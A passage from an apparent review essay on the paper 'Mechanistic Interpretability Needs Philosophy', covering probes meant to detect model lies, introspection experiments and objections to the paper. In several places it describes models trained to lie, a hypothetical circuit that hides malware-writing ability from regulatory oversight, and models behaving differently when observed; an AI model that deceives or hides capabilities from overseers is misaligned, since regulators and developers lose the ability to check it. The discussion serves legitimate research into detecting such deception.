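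Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The drop may occur because probes partly detect the prompt's pressure to lie, which is absent when training produced the lie. If so, high scores on prompted lies would greatly overstate how well probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it outputs.

### An objection to looking inside for beliefs

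Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for examining a model's internals are too fragile to settle whether it has beliefs. They think Marks and Tegmark's results suggest a representation that is accurate and uniform, but they cite other philosophers who find the evidence unclear on whether the model uses it. Their main worry is that a state could meet the criteria for belief without being one.

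A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, build a consistent case on that assumption and act on it throughout the trial without believing it. Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which depends on what is practically at stake. A probe that has learned only to separate true statements from false ones does not test for this difference.

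Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about intentions, which deception requires. In separate work, Iwan Williams discussed experiments in which a Claude model wrote rhyming couplets. The model seemed to have settled on one rhyme, but a rhyme it did not choose still influenced the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment typical of human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind, which can affect how they carry out the main one.

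They want researchers to start with behaviour and observe how it changes with different prompts, tools, conversation histories and training. They expect interpretability to be a smaller part of the answer, but they do not reject it.

Friedman and Duede's objection is strongest against probes tested in only one kind of setting. A researcher could also change the evidence or raise the stakes and see whether the probe's reading changes along with the model's answers. Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset for this would itself be a research task, which is a reason to do the research. They also acknowledge that behavioural studies are limited because a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Williams and colleagues also want both kinds of evidence, so the two positions differ mainly in emphasis. The objection depends on a philosophical distinction between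 belief and acceptance, so it gives experimenters another reason to talk to philosophers, even if it makes lie detection look harder.

### Whether models can report on themselves

If a model could introspect, researchers might simply ask it about its internal states. But a model can say plausible things about itself without introspecting, because its training text describes language models and it can draw conclusions from its own earlier answers. The philosopher Robert Long proposed in 2023 that tests of introspection should control for what a model could infer without it.

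Felix Binder and colleagues built such a control into *Looking Inward* (2025). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of it. If the examples contained everything relevant, the second model should have done as well as the first. The first did better, which suggests that it had some information about itself that its outputs did not contain. This worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

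Long co-wrote *Looking Inward*, which is better evidence of a philosopher's involvement than a citation would be. But psychologists also know how to control for inference, so the team might have used the same design without a philosopher.

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic took a more direct approach in 2025. Lindsey identified an activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Lindsey knew which concept had been added and so could compare the model's report with its actual state. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. In some cases it reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

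This addresses the same problem as Long's proposal, but the shared aim does not establish that Lindsey got the idea from Long.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald found in 2026 that models can detect that something was injected but not what it was. In terms of vehicles and contents, a model might register an unusual change in a vehicle without having access to its content. That would be little help with lie detection, since a researcher who asks a model what it believes needs to learn the content.

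The introspection studies fit the idea of philosophy as "an ongoing partner" better than the belief studies do. Long and Lederman helped run experiments, while Levinstein and Herrmann influenced Marks and Tegmark from outside.

### Three circuits that conceal information

Even with a reliable detector, developers would have to decide which concealment to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. The first detects regulatory oversight and hides dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to write malware. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. When a user describes symptoms such as sharp chest pain, the third withholds diagnostic information and tells the user to seek emergency care. They would remove the first, keep the second, and keep the third while checking that it recognises emergencies correctly.

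They suggest that standard interpretability methods might flag all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism, because each conceals information that the model contains. By their definition, however, concealing information is not enough for deception. A model that openly refuses to give an address does not try to make anyone believe something false. Only the first circuit is a clear candidate, and even it would need to involve something like an intention to mislead the regulator.

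The three descriptions also don't refer to a single mechanism in the sense that Williams and colleagues recommend, which depends on parts, activities and organisation. One circuit has to detect an inspection, another a request for an address, and another a medical emergency. A researcher could probably tell them apart by tracing them back to their inputs.

They might still share a later part that suppresses an answer when any of the three is triggered. If a developer disabled that part to stop the model from hiding its capabilities from regulators, the model might also start giving out home addresses. The developer would have to weigh one effect against the other or look for a change to make earlier in the network. Studying the network's wiring would not settle how much either effect matters.

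Most engineers could decide the first two circuits without an ethicist. The medical circuit is harder. Someone far from a hospital might need to know the likely diagnosis, and a model could give it along with the advice to get help. Whether the model may withhold the diagnosis for the user's own good is a question about paternalism, on which philosophers have written a great deal. Williams and colleagues say that developers should preserve the circuit, but they give no argument for withholding the diagnosis, although a philosophical argument would have been most useful here.

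## Objections to the paper and how researchers have responded

Williams and colleagues answer six objections from a sceptic who might accept every example so far but still doubt that interpretability researchers should spend time with philosophers. In May 2026 they added two of the six, in which the sceptic demands proof that philosophy helps and asks what anyone is supposed to do in response.

### Whether philosophers are up to the job

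One objection is that philosophers theorise without experiments, and that real networks are too messy to understand that way. Williams and colleagues think this is a fair complaint about philosophy that relies on reasoning alone, but they reply that many philosophers now work closely with experimental results and some take part in the experiments. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann retested the lie detectors, and Harding turned philosophical conditions on representation into tests.

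This concedes too much. The most original point in Levinstein and Herrmann's critique was that a probe meant to detect "true" might instead detect "true and commonly believed", and they needed no experiment to make it. Harding's main example is imaginary. Experiments on small networks take fairly few resources, and the harder part is often working out what a result would mean, which researchers can do without running the experiment.

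Another worry is that philosophers know too little about machine learning. Williams and colleagues accept that some do, but they point to a growing number with training in computer science or neuroscience and say that collaborators need complementary strengths. This is a good defence of joint work, but it is weaker for philosophers working alone. Even joint work doesn't rule out technical mistakes. Williams and colleagues include computer scientists, yet they probably underestimate how easily researchers could tell the paper's three "deceptive" circuits apart.

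Philosophy journals are also slow. Levinstein and Herrmann posted their critique in 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2024. By then developers had released much stronger models, so the critique's accuracy figures were quickly outdated, though its point about common belief remained relevant.

### Whether researchers can do the philosophy themselves

Even if the field needs philosophy, it may not need philosophers, because scientists could do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that scientists can do good philosophy, and give Alan Turing as an example. But they think that doing it well takes training and knowing what philosophers have already written. They also think philosophers find it easier to question a project's assumptions because they don't have to build anything. In support, they cite an article in which neuroscientists discuss how a "philosopher's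 toolkit" might help them. Other neuroscientists are less enthusiastic about philosophy, as the title of Konrad Kording's *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (2026) suggests.

Researchers who don't know the philosophical literature may reinvent its ideas. In 2016, Feraz Azhar proposed in a philosophy journal that the vehicles of content in some neural networks are polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of activation space. In 2022, Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed polytopes as units for interpreting networks. Williams and colleagues cite Azhar among philosophers who anticipated the field's recent debates about how networks represent things. But the example only partly supports the paper's case, because although reading Azhar might have saved some time, the field got to polytopes anyway.

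Some of the best evidence that researchers can manage by themselves comes from Jang's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, even though it calls for philosophers to work inside AI research and study it as it happens. Jang's case study is an analysis of mechanistic interpretability by Lee Sharkey, who is an interpretability researcher. The analysis draws on Thomas Kuhn, who described sciences as alternating between settled periods and crises. Sharkey was also lead author on the review that supplied the three open problems.

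*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is a more mixed case. Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, developed their own philosophical account of the field's explanations. They also talked to philosophers, which brings their approach not far from what Williams and colleagues want. In the preprint's acknowledgements, they thank the philosophers Nick Shea and Barnaby Crook as well as interpretability researchers.

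A related objection is that interpretability researchers already engage with philosophy. Williams and colleagues reply that they often do so selectively, and that regular collaboration would keep borrowed ideas accurate and up to date. Their 2025 text named Judea Pearl, Daniel Dennett and Imre Lakatos as philosophers whom researchers cite. Pearl is a computer scientist, but many philosophers use his theory of causation, so the border between the disciplines is not very clear.

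Some interpretability research also applies philosophical ideas rather than just citing them. Researchers commonly test whether a component matters by disabling it and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose a network has two circuits, each able to produce the answer "Rome" on its own. Disabling either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the test suggests that neither matters, but disabling both would stop the network from producing the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has long been a standard problem for David Lewis's 1973 theory, which defines causes by what would have happened without them. Aaron Mueller, an interpretability researcher, applied the problem to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). His paper is good evidence that the philosophical literature is useful to interpretability researchers, but not that they need outsiders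 to read it for them.

### From helping to being needed

The best evidence Williams and colleagues can offer sceptics who demand proof is philosophers' past contributions. Philosophers' criticisms influenced later experiments on belief, and they helped to run some of the experiments on introspection.

Showing that the field needs philosophers requires knowing what would have happened without them. "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" uses cases in which philosophers took part, but does not compare them with similar problems that researchers solved without philosophers.

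Psychology has a clearer case. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that a chimpanzee could pick out the solution to a person's problem, such as reaching some bananas, and suggested that it understood what the person wanted. Three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, separately suggested that a better test of whether an animal understands beliefs would use someone whose belief is false. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried this with children. They told a story in which a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out, then asked the children where the boy would look for it. Variants of this test became standard in developmental psychology.

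Three philosophers independently suggested much the same experiment, so it is reasonable to think that their training had something to do with it, though the psychologists might eventually have thought of it themselves. Interpretability does not yet have such a clear example of philosophers contributing to research.

"Needs" is also common in titles. Williams and colleagues cite *Physics Needs Philosophy* and *Economics Still Needs Philosophy*. In other titles from 2026, interpretability needs behaviour (Friedman and Duede) and a "logic of inference". Interpretability research is making progress without fully having any of these, so "needs" presumably means that each would help a lot.

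The authors say in the November 2026 conclusion that "meaningful progress in the field is often predicated on handling these concepts carefully". This claim is easier to defend than the title, but researchers can handle concepts carefully without a philosopher, just as doctors can run simple statistical tests without a statistician.

Doctors still bring statisticians into large trials because design mistakes are expensive and may not be visible in the results. The problem of common belief is a mistake of this kind, because a probe's score would not reveal it. This seems a better argument for involving philosophers than their track record. It applies much more to belief and deception than to curve detectors, which a researcher can test by drawing more curves.

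### What the authors recommend

Williams and colleagues make practical suggestions for individuals, institutions and the field as a whole. They direct individual researchers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the journal *Philosophy Compass* and several series of academic handbooks and short introductions. Researchers looking for a philosopher who works on interpretability can start with the authors the paper cites.

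The authors' own collaboration across two Copenhagen departments is an example of what is possible at the institutional level. Jang's proposal would go further by placing philosophers where the newest research happens.

The field mainly needs places to meet. "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" mentions two at large machine learning conferences, a 2026 workshop on philosophy and machine learning at ICML and the position paper track at NeurIPS. The 2026 NeurIPS call for position papers encouraged methods from other disciplines, and the organisers said they wanted to accept a broader range of papers. Conferences had therefore already begun to do some of what the paper recommends.

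"Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" also asks philosophers to make their work useful, comprehensible and easy to find. This may be the harder part of its proposal, since a researcher trying to fix a probe that fails on negated sentences will not want to read a philosophy handbook. Harding's tests are a good example to follow because researchers can use them without first settling what representation is.

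Following the paper's recommendations would take few resources, so it could be worth doing even if the field would survive without it. However, "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" does not offer a way to tell whether the recommendations have worked. A simple check would be to record each time a philosopher's comment changes an experiment before anyone runs it. A few years of such records would be better evidence than a selection of successful cases.

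### Publication and reception

As of early December 2026, the paper is available as a preprint, and its acceptance by a conference or journal remains unconfirmed. In the November 2026 version, Williams and colleagues thank three anonymous referees and an area chair at NeurIPS, so the paper was reviewed there, but NeurIPS also reviews papers it rejects. The text also refers to the track "hosting this paper", but Williams and colleagues had already used that phrase in May, before the 24 September date NeurIPS had scheduled for its decisions on position papers. In June, Iwan Williams's page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, listed no venue for the paper.

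The paper has drawn little direct response. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz cite it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses interpretability findings to distinguish several kinds of understanding, such as having a concept, keeping track of facts, and grasping a principle that connects those facts. Their work is a good example of contact between the two fields, but it mostly uses interpretability to help philosophy rather than the reverse. Friedman and Duede criticise the general practice of looking inside models for beliefs, so their article is better read as parallel work than as a reply.

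Outside philosophy, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) list the paper as a reference. The first covers rigour in AI generally, and the second covers making interpretability part of how developers design systems. Neither responds to the case for philosophy, and a reference is weak evidence that the paper changed anyone's methods.

No interpretability researcher appears to have published a direct reply. Williams and colleagues thank the NeurIPS reviewers, two named individuals, a technology and philosophy reading group in Copenhagen, and an audience at a conference on the philosophy of AI in Amsterdam. The lack of a reply is a little awkward because the paper asks interpretability researchers to change what they do, though they may agree with it or may not have read it.

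Some researchers do want to collaborate with philosophers. In a forum post, *The Strange Science of Interpretability*, Ayonrinde invited philosophers, neuroscientists and specialists in human-computer interaction to contribute to the field. But the post promotes Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own papers, so it isn't evidence that Williams and colleagues persuaded anyone.

### Other remedies

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports growing calls for firmer foundations in interpretability. Many of the proposed remedies are more technical than conceptual analysis and address different mistakes.

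Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the remedy closest to philosophy. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about things that really exist in it), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science to set out what makes one explanation better than another. For example, a table of every input and its output might describe a network's behaviour perfectly, but it would be neither simple nor unifying.

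These criteria help researchers choose among explanations that meet Williams and colleagues' standard for decompositions. They may still leave more than one candidate, since a preference for simplicity did so even for the tiny network that Méloux and colleagues studied. The criteria also don't determine whether a well-explained state is a belief. Developing such criteria is itself philosophy of science, so it is a stronger objection to the claim that the field needs philosophers than to the claim that it needs philosophy.

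Causal inference gives researchers rules about which conclusions an experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. If a probe can detect "plural" in a network's activations, the researcher has found an association. If changing those activations makes the network produce singular verbs more often, the researcher also knows the average effect of an intervention. Neither result establishes a counterfactual, which is what the network would have done on a particular occasion if something inside it had been different.

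Causal inference gives researchers a stricter and more useful standard than a general warning that correlation is not enough, but they cannot use it to decide what to call the thing that changed. If intervening on a direction in a model's activations makes the model label false statements as true, the effect is the same size whether the researcher describes the direction as "true" or "commonly believed". A philosopher can point out that these are different hypotheses, and someone then has to test them on statements for which their predictions differ, such as truths that few people believe.

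Statistical testing is a way to catch meaningless results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. These regions passed by chance, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

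The same thing can happen with a large dictionary of features. If a researcher checks 50,000 features for a link with deception, using a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, about 50 will pass even if none is related to deception. Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against serious alternatives.

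Conceptual analysis can't replace statistical testing. A philosopher with a flawless definition of deception could still mistake chance results for evidence of it. But a probe that detects common belief instead of its intended target would easily beat a random-network baseline, because common belief is a real pattern in the model. Researchers can use statistical tests to compare alternative explanations, but they have to think of those explanations first.

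*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists linear encoding among the assumptions that interpretability researchers make. A theory of how networks learn might also establish when this assumption holds, which work on the concept of representation could not do.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers share replications and partial results on a platform for continuous review, and that experts turn good practices into guidelines. If philosophers took part, the platform could spread their criticism much faster than a journal would.

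### Pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who would rather judge methods by results pose a more basic challenge. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno designed a 2026 ICML workshop around the disagreement between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

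The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows the appeal of this approach. In March 2025, the team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and it made research on them a lower priority. The team could compare the two methods without settling what a feature is or whether a network has one true set of features, and philosophers could have discussed those questions for years without learning which method worked better.

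The pragmatists agree with Williams and colleagues on one point, since explanatory pluralists also judge a decomposition partly by how well it serves a purpose. But the pragmatists reached a similar view through disappointing experiments, which is further evidence that researchers can change their assumptions without a philosopher's help.

A weak point of their approach is the choice of task. For example, a team that tested lie detectors only on prompted lies would have missed how much worse most of Cooney's detectors did on models trained to lie. Someone had to ask what else counts as lying to find that difference.

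A pragmatist could correctly answer that Cooney exposed the gap by building a harder test, as pragmatists recommend. But Cooney first had to decide what would show that a model believed something other than what it said. One of Cooney's checks, whether the hidden belief carried over to new tasks, is close to two of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief.
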